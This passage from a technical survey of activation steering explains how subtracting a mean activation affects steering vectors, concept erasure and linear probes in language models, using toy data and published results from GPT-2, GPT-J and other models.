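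GPT-3.5 wrote 200 short stories each for fantasy, science fiction and sport, and the researchers averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over each genre. At layer 29 of 48, all three raw means had the same five top tokens in the same order: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the general mean, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "cheering" for sport.

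In layer 1, the raw means already differed between genres, and the fantasy list included "maiden" and "magical". That fits the small offset in the earliest layers of GPT-2 XL. The exact layers are a little uncertain, because the same set of centered lists appears under layer 29 in ojorgensen's post and under layer 1 in the paper. In both sources, the raw lists for the middle of the network are identical or nearly so across genres.

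A vector can produce sensible words under the logit lens and still steer badly, so the researchers also tested generated text. They gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic comments and let it complete them with one of these interventions:

- the centered mean of "loving" paragraphs written by GPT-3.5
- the raw mean of the same paragraphs
- the centered mean of non-toxic comments
- the ActAdd vector, "Love" minus "Hate"
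- no steering

One classifier scored the completions for sentiment and another for toxicity. The researchers tuned the steering strength to minimize toxicity. The centered "loving" vector produced the most positive and least toxic text, ahead of the raw mean of the same paragraphs. The centered non-toxic vector lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive, as one would hope from its target data. The paper shows these results only as plots. Neither classifier measures coherence, and some of the printed completions are close to gibberish.

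To test steering between story genres, the researchers cut stories in half and had GPT-2 Small write 80 more tokens while they steered it towards a different genre. They then counted word stems that occurred in only one genre's data set. Compared with unsteered text, words from the target genre became more frequent and words from the original genre less frequent. This comparison shows that centered vectors work, but not that they work better than raw ones.

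The printed examples also suggest that the sports vector contained more than sport. It was supposed to turn science fiction into sports stories, but the continuations are about swords, wars and dying mothers, and none mentions a game. The average over 200 dramatic sports stories may well have captured the drama as much as the sport.

The clearest evidence for mean-centering comes from function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as naming the capital of a country. The simple way to compute a function vector is to average the model's last-token activations over many prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Adding the vector while the model reads only "England:" should then produce "London". Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the mean over their general text from this simple average in GPT-J-6B. At layer 15, the average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%.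 Most of the improvement came from naming capitals and translating English words into French. Accuracy rose only slightly for antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals.

However, centering did not help at every layer. The researchers expected it to help most where anisotropy was highest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict how much it helped.

The two need not go together, because anisotropy depends on the offset's length relative to the spread of all activations, while the direction of a raw mean depends on the offset's length relative to the concept's own component. In the toy data, shortening the offset from 100 to 2 would reduce its share of the mean squared length from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the raw mean would then be (2, 1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.45 with the concept's direction. A layer can therefore have almost no measurable anisotropy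 and still have an offset that is long compared with a weak concept. The effect of adding the offset also depends on how later blocks process it, which can't be measured from the geometry of one layer.

In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the function-vector test on GPT-J-6B. They averaged over 100 prompts with ten examples each and took the general mean from the same 200 passages that Jorgensen and colleagues used. They tested each vector on 1,000 inputs, with five repetitions. For each method, they searched over layers and strengths and reported the best result.

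They also tested multiplying the activation by a matrix, called a conceptor, instead of adding a vector. The conceptor is computed from the mean squares and products of the coordinates over the task's activations. It preserves the directions in which those activations are large and shrinks the others. For the centered version, they subtracted the general mean from the activation, applied the conceptor and added the mean back.

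| Task | Vector, raw | Vector, centered | Conceptor, raw | Conceptor, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalization | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Average | 46.9% | 61.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |

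Centering raised the average by almost 15 percentage points for steering vectors and about one point for conceptors. This is probably because the offset dominates a single average vector but takes up only one of the thousands of directions in a conceptor's matrix. The raw conceptor beat the centered steering vector on every task, so for these tasks the choice of method mattered more than centering.

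Each vector used its own best layer and strength, so a badly chosen strength for the raw mean does not fully explain the gain from centering. But this test used the same model, kind of task and reference text as the first, and the model, GPT-J, is strongly anisotropic. Llama-2 7B is much less anisotropic, but Jorgensen and colleagues print only one successful example of a centered vector for it, which adds a magical fairy to a story about a boy playing football, and they give no comparison with a raw mean. It is therefore unclear how much centering helps in less anisotropic models.

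### Choosing what to subtract

Every estimator except the raw mean removes what the target examples share with a reference set, so the concept the vector represents depends on the reference set as much as on the target examples.

*General text* is easy to collect and works for any concept, including those without an obvious opposite, such as fantasy. But everything unusual about the target set stays in the vector. In the function-vector experiments, for instance, the target activations all came from the last token of a list of examples, while the reference activations came from every position in ordinary passages. The centered vector therefore probably included something like "end of a list of examples" as well as the task.

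*Text of the same kind* removes more. In ojorgensen's post, the centered sports vector gave tokens such as "swirling", "clenched" and "longing", which suit dramatic fiction in general. Subtracting the mean over stories of several genres instead gave "applause", "cheering", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". This is a single example, and the post describes its evidence as anecdotal, but the change is what the algebra predicts:

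(sport + story + offset) − (story + offset) = sport

Subtracting *an opposite concept* doubles the signal in the toy data, from 1 to 2, but it also removes whatever the two concepts share. Love and hate are both strong emotions, so the difference between them should contain little emotional intensity. A researcher who wants the model to write with more feeling would do better to subtract neutral text.

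Recent work often subtracts *the average of many other concepts*. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 11 languages by taking the language's mean activation and subtracting the mean over the other ten. Much of their text consisted of professional translations of the same sentences, so its content was the same in every language and cancelled along with the offset.

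Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, instead subtracted the average of all the class means, including the target's. This sounds like a different method, but it gives the same direction when all classes have equal weight. Let mₖ be the mean of class k, rₖ the average of the other K − 1 class means, and m̄ the average of all K. Then m̄ = (mₖ + (K − 1)rₖ)/K, and so

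mₖ − m̄ = ((K − 1)/K)(mₖ − rₖ)

A steering vector can be computed by subtracting from a class's mean either the average of all the class means or the average of the other classes' means. Both vectors point in the same direction, but the first is shorter. With 11 languages, it is 10/11 as long as the second. With two classes, it is half the ordinary contrastive vector. Averaging the class means, rather than pooling all the examples, keeps a class with many examples from dominating the average that is subtracted.

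The vector still depends on which other classes are in the reference. Three of the 11 languages, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, are Slavic. Two of the ten languages in the reference for Slovak share its Slavic features, so the subtraction removes about a fifth of them. Subtracting Czech from Slovak would completely remove whatever the two languages share, and would be the better choice for a model that keeps switching from one to the other.

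Cegin and colleagues also computed what they call a quality vector. For each language, they used the same human-written target texts as for the language vector but subtracted the mean over back-translated versions produced by a translation model. Changing only the reference in this way gave the two vectors a strongly negative cosine similarity for most languages, although this varied with the model and was most pronounced in early layers. In those cases, the back-translated text lay further along the language direction than the human-written text.

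The researchers used each kind of vector to steer four models while the models wrote training examples for text classifiers, and then compared these classifiers with ones trained on unsteered output. When the prompts contained no examples, language vectors raised the classifiers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.7 to 3.2 points on average, depending on the model and layer. Quality vectors raised it by 2.0 to 4.6 points. The study did not test raw means, so it did not measure how much the subtraction contributed.

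Xenos and colleagues compared two references directly on AxBench, a benchmark where a language model scores steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses a concept, follows the instruction and stays fluent. In all three models they tested, subtracting the mean of all class means scored higher than subtracting the mean of a single class, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points judging from the differences they report. Both subtractions cancel the offset, so removing it cannot explain the gain. The broader reference presumably removes features that examples of different concepts share with each other but not with the single reference class.

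*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used a similar reference to test introspection. It added representations of known concepts to a model's activations and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own state. A related study, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), computed concept vectors from nouns such as "dust", "satellites" and "trumpets", paired with a large set of baseline words. The reference matters in such experiments because, if the vector contained the offset, a model might detect and report a general disturbance whatever the concept was.

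### Confounds that survive the subtraction

An offset cancels because it is the same in both sets, but a topic, writing style or text length cancels only if it is equally common in both. Suppose the class A examples come from documents where the large coordinate averages 102, and the class B examples from documents where it averages 100. The contrastive vector is then (2, 2, 0), with a cosine of 0.71, however many examples the researcher collects.

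A difference in text length can have this effect through the massive activations on first tokens. If the class A texts are 64 tokens long and the class B texts 128, first tokens make up twice as large a share of class A. With the values from the toy data, the noise coordinate averages 31.2 in class A and 15.6 in class B, so the contrastive vector points almost entirely along a coordinate unrelated to the class. Excluding first tokens from both classes fixes this.

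Xenos and colleagues measured the effect of deliberately adding a confound to the data. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topics, and built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed set, the vector centered on the mean of class means had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that topic's direction, and its AxBench score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back up to 0.583, so the topic contamination accounts for essentially the whole loss.

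That repair requires knowing which topic is the problem, but the researchers' own method needs no topic labels. It finds directions in which the target's activations are large and those of the other classes are small, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies in those directions. This method scored 0.543 on the skewed data. In a separate test of the full method, five to ten other concepts were enough for most of the benefit, 20 gave the best score and 50 did slightly worse. Those numbers may not apply to centering alone.

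A researcher who controls the data can avoid the problem by balancing the data. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with three slots, each of which could hold any month. They ran each of the 1,728 combinations once, so each month in one slot appeared equally often with every pair of months in the other two. Subtracting the mean over all prompts from the mean over prompts with January in the first slot therefore exactly cancels anything that depends on the second or third slot alone.

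The reference mean in that experiment covers only one prompt template, so it contains both the offset and everything the template adds. Arora and colleagues found that activations grow considerably longer from layer to layer and that most of this growth comes from the mean. This is another reason to compute a separate mean for each layer.

### Sampling error

A contrastive vector computed from a small data set can be inaccurate even when the data are perfectly balanced. If each class has n independent examples and a coordinate has variance σ² within each class, the difference between the two class means has an error variance of 2σ²/n in that coordinate.

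The large coordinate in the toy data has a standard deviation of 5. With 25 examples per class, the typical error in that coordinate of the vector is 5 × √(2/25), or 1.41, while the true difference in the class coordinate is 2. The vector is then roughly (1.41, 2, 0), and its cosine with the class direction is 2/√6, or 0.82. The smaller error in the noise coordinate reduces this to 0.81. Reaching 0.95 takes about 120 examples per class, and reaching 0.99 takes about 640.

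Centering does not help here either, because the same constant drops out of both class means. The error comes from the spread of the data, so it falls mostly on the outlier coordinates with the largest variance. For a true difference d and a total variance V within each class, a rough estimate is

cos² ≈ ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + 2V/n)

As with the data-set mean, n counts independent texts rather than tokens.

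For a mean-centered vector, the sampling error comes almost entirely from the target examples, since general text is plentiful. With 25 class A examples and an exact μ, the typical error in the large coordinate is 1. The signal is also 1, because μ lies halfway between the classes, so the cosine is 0.71. If the concept is rare in general text, μ lies close to m₀. The signal is then nearly 2 and the cosine about 0.89, which is higher than for the contrastive vector from 25 examples per class. Mean-centering is therefore a good choice for a rare concept with few examples, as long as the reference text matches the examples in other respects.

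Matched pairs reduce the error of a contrastive vector. Two sentences that differ in a single word have similar values in most coordinates, so the variation they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the large coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, its error variance drops to a tenth, and 25 pairs give a cosine of about 0.98. The formula is the same with or without pairing, because the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the class means.

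Zeng and colleagues used 100 such pairs for each concept. A typical text pair was "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and they took the activation at the last token. Because the pairs match so closely, the vector also contains whatever else distinguishes the words "happy" and "sad". Varying the words as well as the subjects would remove these other differences, but adding more pairs from the same template would not.

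The split-half check for the data-set mean also works for a steering vector. Let h be the cosine similarity between the vectors from two random halves of the examples. The vector from all the examples then has a cosine of roughly

√(2h / (1 + h))

with the vector that unlimited data of the same kind would give. In the toy data with 50 examples per class, each half gives a vector with a typical cosine of 0.82, the two halves have a cosine of about 0.67 with each other, and the formula gives 0.89 for the full set. The split should keep all tokens of a text, and both members of a pair, in the same half. A skewed topic affects both halves equally, so h can be close to 1 for a vector that points mostly at the topic.

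## Applying a steering vector: strength and reference point

A researcher applying a steering vector must choose how far to push activations along its direction. If the intervention removes the activation's component along that direction or sets it to a chosen value, the researcher must also choose the point from which to measure that component. The offset affects both choices, even when the vector itself contains none of it.

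### Units of strength

The table shows the size of the shift each common convention produces in the toy data, where the contrastive vector v is (0, 2, 0) and r is the average length of the activations at the layer.

| Convention | Added vector | Setting | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw length | αv | α = 1 | 2 |
| Unit length times a constant | αv / ‖v‖ | α = 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of the layer's average length | crv / ‖v‖ | c = 0.05 | 5 |
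| Fraction of each token's length | c‖x‖v / ‖v‖ | c = 0.05 | 5, but 100 on a first token with a massive activation |

If the steering vector keeps its raw length, α = 1 moves the average class B activation exactly to the class A mean. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses this convention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales the vector to unit length and adds a multiple of it at every token in layer 40. Xenos and colleagues set the length of the added vector to a fraction of the length of each token's activation.

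In the toy data, a steering vector scaled to 5% of the typical activation norm has length 5, which is 2.5 times the gap between the classes. It is this large because the offset makes the activations longer without moving the classes apart. If the offset were zero, a typical activation would have length 5.3, and 5% of that would be 0.26. Removing the large coordinate as well would reduce that to 0.09. The gap between the classes is 2 in all three cases.

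Expressing steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length is still useful because RMSNorm makes a 5% push the same size in the next block's input whatever the length was. But that push can span a different number of class gaps in different layers. Suppose two layers both have a class gap of 2, one with an offset of 100 and the other with an offset of 10. A 5% push is 2.5 gaps in the first layer and 0.28 gaps in the second. If later blocks are adapted to the gaps they normally receive, the first layer will look far more steerable at 5% only because its offset is longer.

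A steering vector that still contains the offset can also make the activation much longer. For example, adding the raw mean of class A, (100, 1, 0), to the average class B activation, (100, −1, 0), gives (200, 0, 0), which is twice as long. After RMSNorm, every coordinate that the vector did not change is therefore half as large as it would have been without steering.

### How recent studies set strength

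The length of a contrastive vector relative to the activations varies widely between real models. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model towards fear at layers 22 to 24, where the average activation was about 244 to 391 long and the difference vectors were 33 to 59 long. Scaling by the activation length would have made one unit of strength about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, so the study rejected it. In this model, 5% of the activation length would be about a third of the difference between the classes. In the toy data, 5% is 2.5 times the difference, because the offset is much longer relative to it.

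Fixed constants carry over between models even less well. Cegin and colleagues used strengths of 25 to 100 for Gemma 2 and 1 to 4 for Llama 3.1. Llama often produced repetitive or empty output at the higher values, while Gemma remained stable even at 100. Cegin and colleagues attribute this difference partly to Gemma's larger activation norms and partly to other differences in architecture.

Such differences can create false trends. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered models towards concepts such as Paris. With raw vectors and a fixed layer and coefficient, the effect grew steadily with model size from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B. But the length of the raw vector relative to the activations varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across these models, with no clear relation to size, so the same coefficient gave interventions of different relative strength.

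They then set strength as a fraction of the activation length and chose the layer and fraction on a separate set of concepts. Steering still worked at every model size, but its effect no longer had a significant trend with size. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible. The original trend also disappeared when the researchers corrected only the units, only the score, or only the fixed layer and coefficient, so raw units were not its only cause.

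Setting strength as a fraction of the activation's length did not produce one setting that suited every model either. With a fixed layer and a steering vector as long as the activation, the share of concepts that passed the researchers' tests ranged from 25% to 88% across the five models. When the researchers chose layers and fractions on separate data, the share ranged from 71% to 100%.

Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then fell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar pattern for a simplified model, in which the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the strength α increases. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it. The position of the peak depends on the context, so the best strength varies between prompts even within one model. Comparing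 two vectors at the same strength can therefore favour whichever is closer to its peak.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, combines two units. He rescales the vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, to their average length m at that layer, multiplies them by α, and also reports the push relative to the average activation length r:

η = |α|m / r

α measures the push relative to typical differences in the data, and η measures it relative to the whole activation. Rescaling hides differences between behaviours. If two vectors have lengths 1 and 3 and both are rescaled to length 2, α = 1 moves activations by twice the gap for the first behaviour and two thirds of the gap for the second.

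Raj chose strengths for four models by maximizing the behavioural effect while limiting the loss of accuracy on three general tests, then checked the chosen settings on new data. Only 37.5% of the nonzero settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when the allowed loss was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. Some settings that passed still reduced abilities outside the three tests, so a strength that looks safe on the data used to select it needs a separate check.

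Whether to scale by each token's length or by the layer's average matters more in some models than in others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measured the length of the last prompt token's activation across ten corpora. The lengths varied relatively little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more in Gemma. Probes given only the length performed near chance, so the length held almost no information about the concepts. Scaling by each token's length in Gemma would therefore vary the steering strength for reasons that have little to do with the concept. For the layer's average, the median is safer than the root mean square. In the toy data with first tokens, the median length is 100 and the root mean square is 203.

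### Removing a component

Adding a vector does not depend on where zero lies. Subtracting a constant from an activation, adding αv and putting the constant back gives x + αv, whatever the constant is. Removing a component is different because one first has to measure it. Let u be a direction of length 1. The component of x along u is u·x if we measure from zero and u·(x − μ) if we measure from the data-set mean, so there are two removal formulas:

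from zero: x − (u·x)u

from the mean: x − (u·(x − μ))u = x − (u·x)u + (u·μ)u

The first formula sets every token's component along u to zero, and the second sets it to the average component, u·μ. Both remove the differences between tokens along u, and their results differ only by the constant vector (u·μ)u, which is zero when u is perpendicular to μ.

The true class direction in the toy data, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to the offset, but an estimated direction may not be. Take (3, 1, 0), the direction that mean-centering produced when the reference mean was 3% too low. At unit length it is (0.95, 0.32, 0). Removing it from the activation (100, 1, 0) gives:

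| Measured from | Component | Subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 95.2 | (90.3, 30.1, 0) | (9.7, −29.1, 0) |
| The mean | 0.32 | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (99.7, 0.9, 0) |

Removing the concept's component measured from zero deletes most of the offset and moves the class coordinate to −29.1, far beyond the class means at +1 and −1. The activation also becomes much shorter, so RMSNorm scales up what is left. The next block receives −1.64 in the class coordinate instead of the usual 0.02. A model might well fail after such a change, much as LLaMA2 failed when researchers set its massive activations to zero, but this failure would not show that the model needed the concept.

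Neither formula removes the difference between the classes, because most of the estimated direction was wrong. The class means differ by (0, 2, 0) before removal and by (−0.6, 1.8, 0) afterwards. Measuring from the mean avoids the side effect but does not correct the direction.

Even a small overlap between u and the offset μ can make the constant (u·μ)u large. If μ has length 100 and its cosine similarity with u is 0.02, the constant is 2 units long, as large as the gap between the classes. A contrastive vector has the same problem whenever the classes differ partly along μ, even though the subtraction cancels the offset itself.

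The reference set also determines what counts as neutral. If the class coordinate is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and 90% of the reference tokens belong to class A, the mean is 0.8. Removal along the true class direction then sets every token's coordinate to 0.8, which makes all tokens look like class A. A mean that gives both classes equal weight would set the coordinate to zero.

### Clamping and combining components

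Clamping sets a component to a chosen value t:

x + (t − u·x)u

Clamping u·x to t = 0 removes the component measured from zero, and clamping it to t = u·μ removes the component measured from the mean. To make tokens resemble class A, one can set t to the average of u·x over class A examples. The result is the same for any reference point, as long as t and u·x are measured from the same one. With the direction (3, 1, 0), the class A average is 95.2 measured from zero and 0.32 measured from the mean, so clamping uncentered activations to 0.32 will delete nearly the whole offset.

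When several components are clamped, setting the second can change the first if their directions are not perpendicular. For example, suppose the class coordinate of (103, 1, 0) has just been set to 1. Removing the component along (3, 1, 0), measured from the mean, gives (100, 0, 0), which returns the class coordinate to zero. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) analyses this problem and replaces the directions with perpendicular ones, so that the order of the operations no longer matters.

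### Affine concept erasure

The mean also appears in the theory of concept erasure. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, looked for the smallest edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Many edits achieve this, including replacing every activation with zero. LEACE is the affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that does so with the smallest mean squared change:

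r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W whitens the centered activation, P keeps the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original activation.

To see why the formula contains μ, take any affine map Ax + b. The constant b shifts all class means equally, so it has no effect on whether they coincide. But it does affect the size of the edit. With x = μ + δ, the edit is

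Ax + b − x = (Aδ − δ) + (Aμ + b − μ)

Because δ averages to zero, the mean squared size of the edit is the mean squared length of the first bracket plus the squared length of the second. The edit is therefore smallest on average when b = μ − Aμ, which makes the second bracket zero. Removal from zero uses b = 0 instead. For the direction (3, 1, 0) in the toy data, the first bracket then contributes 22.7 and the second 9,000, so 99.7% of the squared change does nothing to erase the concept.

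LEACE also corrects for outlier coordinates. With two classes, d for the difference between their means and Σ for the covariance matrix, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − (q·(x − μ) / q·d) d, where q = Σ⁻¹d

LEACE moves activations along d but measures them along q, which gives less weight to coordinates with a large variance. Suppose the class means differ by (3, 1, 0), and a token's large coordinate is 5 above the mean for some unrelated reason. Because of those 5 units, ordinary removal from the mean would subtract (4.5, 1.5, 0), while LEACE would subtract only (1.3, 0.4, 0).

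*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that removal from zero is the same as LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. It proved the same for concept switching, which reverses a component by subtracting it twice, x − 2(u·x)u. Uncentered activations with outlier coordinates meet neither condition. With the direction (3, 1, 0), switching from zero turns (100, 1, 0) into (−80.6, −59.2, 0), while switching from the mean gives (99.4, 0.8, 0).

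Classes with equal means can still differ in ways that reveal a concept. *MANCE* (2026) points out that they can have different covariances, which a nonlinear probe can detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance when both groups have the same average score.

Erasure may also be the wrong goal. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, argue that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. They therefore looked for the smallest affine edit that moves only the unwanted class, so that its mean matches the other class's mean. The solution is to add m₁ − m₀ to activations of the unwanted class, where m₀ is that class's mean and m₁ the other's. This is an ordinary contrastive vector at α = 1, and it needs no reference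 point. A second version also matches the covariances:

A(x − m₀) + m₁

Here the reference point matters again, because the matrix A stretches activations and has to stretch them around their own mean.

### Predictors of unreliable steering

Even a well-scaled vector steers some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 data sets of two-choice questions on Llama-2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector, which he measured with the discriminability index:

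d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′ to shorten the search for good settings, because computing d′ requires only the activations already collected to build the vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 data sets. They measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the target answer grew with steering strength. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the contrastive vector divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and remained a good predictor after they controlled for layer and data set.

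Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether centering activations or removing outlier coordinates makes steering more reliable. Centering leaves a contrastive vector and all of these predictors unchanged, so it cannot make the vector steer better.

Outlier coordinates could matter more. In the toy data, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4/54, or 0.07, but it would be 1 without the large coordinate. Along the true class direction, d′ is 2 either way. A low ratio can therefore come from a weak concept or from an unrelated noisy coordinate.

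The ratio is also related to sampling error, because the accuracy estimate in the previous section depends only on this ratio and the number of examples. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, where they knew the true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with the vector's alignment to that direction. This suggests some vectors steer badly because they are inaccurate. But sampling error should matter little in large data sets. Vector length may explain part of the correlation instead. If strength multiplies the raw vector, a longer vector gives a larger push at the same setting, and the ratio also rises with length. Repeating the comparison with pushes of equal length would distinguish these explanations.

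*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) diagnoses some steering failures from the sign of a component, which can depend on the reference point. In the most common type of failure, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation had a negative component along the steering vector. The paper concludes that the model does not encode the concept for those prompts, but this follows only if the component is measured from a suitable reference point. In the toy data, with the direction (−3, 1, 0), each class's average activation has a component of about −95 when measured from zero, so a negative sign would not indicate whether the concept is present.

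## Training a linear probe: intercept, centering and standardization

Preprocessing activations can change which linear probe training produces, how long training takes and how well the probe works on new data. These effects depend heavily on whether the probe has an intercept and whether training penalizes large weights. Preprocessing cannot break the model as a badly measured removal can, because the probe only reads the activations.

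### Changes that leave the predictions the same

Most researchers train linear probes with logistic regression. It turns the score s = w·x + b into a probability,

P(class A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and chooses w and b to make the true labels as probable as possible. Training usually adds a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small and limits overfitting. The intercept b normally has no penalty.

Suppose we subtract a constant vector c from every activation. The same weights with the intercept b + w·c give every example its old score:

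w·(x − c) + (b + w·c) = w·x + b

The penalty is also the same, because w has not changed. Every probe on the raw data therefore has a counterpart on the shifted data with the same predictions and the same regularized loss, so centering does not change the weights or predictions of the exact optimum.

This argument fails if the probe has no intercept, because no term can then cancel w·c. It also fails if the penalty includes the intercept. For example, a probe on the toy data with weights (0.057, 1, 0) needs an intercept of −5.7 to cancel the offset. The squared weights sum to 1.0 and the squared intercept is 32, so nearly the whole penalty would come from the intercept. Centering the data first would reduce the required intercept to zero.

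Rescaling coordinates usually changes a penalized probe, with or without an intercept. If we divide a coordinate by 10, the probe can keep its predictions by multiplying that coordinate's weight by 10, but this raises the penalty on that weight by a factor of 100.

| Training method | After a shift | After rescaling single coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | same | same |
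| Logistic regression, penalty on weights only | same | different |
| Logistic regression, penalty on weights and intercept | different | different |
| Logistic regression, no intercept and no penalty | different | same |

The rows without a penalty assume that the classes overlap. When there are more coordinates than examples, which is common for probes, some plane almost always separates the training classes perfectly, and the weights then grow without limit. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that logistic regression in this case approaches the plane with the widest margin between the classes. The margin is a distance, so it depends on the scale of each coordinate. Shifting the data can matter too, because gradient descent treats the intercept as one more weight and favours solutions with small ‖w‖² + b².

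### How an offset slows training

A probe can also differ from the optimum because training stopped too early. The step size in gradient descent must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, or the weights overshoot. At the start of training, the curvature for each weight is proportional to the mean square of its coordinate. In the toy data, the mean square is 10,025 for the large coordinate and 2 for the class coordinate.

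With a step size suited to the large coordinate, the class weight needs about 5,000 steps to move roughly two thirds of the way to its best value. Centering reduces the mean square of the large coordinate to 25, and the class weight then needs only about 12 steps to move as far. After standardization, all coordinates have a mean square of 1 and their weights train at the same speed.

The intercept can take much longer to learn. If we raise the weight of the large coordinate by 0.01 and lower the intercept by 1, the average score stays the same, so the loss hardly changes. Gradient descent would need about four million steps to converge on this combination of weight and intercept with the raw toy data, compared with about 25 after centering. Adam handles coordinates of different sizes better, but a change in the weight of a coordinate with a large mean can still offset a change in the intercept.

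Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes have an intercept, and the paper's list of training settings includes no centering or scaling. They were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam typically moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so neither the weights nor the intercept can each move much more than 0.1 over the 1,000 steps. If the offset adds several units to every score, the intercept cannot move far enough to cancel it, so the weights have to.

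In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe trained with the same infrastructure had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an earlier logistic regression. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The two probes were about equal on three news data sets, but on a data set about virtue ethics the new probe scored 0.67 and the earlier one scored 0.99. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

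The short training distance supports that explanation. An offset may have added to the problem, but they did not test centering. AUROC does not depend on the intercept, so an uncancelled offset could have lowered it only by distorting the weights during training.

The two probes also received different inputs. The earlier probe, from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), used the activation at the last token, while the new one used the average over all tokens. In a model with massive activations, such an average depends strongly on text length unless it excludes the first token.

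### The difference-of-means probe

The simplest probe needs no optimization. It uses the contrastive vector as its weights, w = m₁ − m₀, and puts the threshold midway between the class means:

b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Centering cannot change its predictions, because the constant cancels in w and b adjusts to match.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 25 toy examples per class, a typical contrastive vector was (1.41, 2, 0). If we use it as a probe, scores average 141 overall, 143 for class A and 139 for class B. Every score is far above zero, so without an intercept the probe puts every example in class A.

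Even with the best threshold, 141, the accuracy is only 61%. The class averages are 4 apart, while scores within a class have a standard deviation of 7.3, nearly all of it from the large coordinate. A probe with the ideal weights, (0, 1, 0), would be right 84% of the time. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is 0.82, so a direction can be fairly close to the ideal one and still classify poorly, because the error in each weight is multiplied by the spread of its coordinate.

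If we standardize the data first, the large coordinate has the same spread as the others. The difference of means then corresponds to the weights (0.057, 1, 0) in the original coordinates, and accuracy rises to 83%, whereas centering alone would leave it at 61%.

### Correcting for the covariance

Standardization does not account for correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 within the classes and a correlation of 0.9, and the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. A difference-of-means probe uses only the first coordinate and reaches 69% accuracy. The second coordinate doesn't distinguish the classes by itself, but it can be used to predict most of the noise in the first. A probe with weights (1, −0.9) subtracts that noise and reaches 87%.

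The general correction is

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

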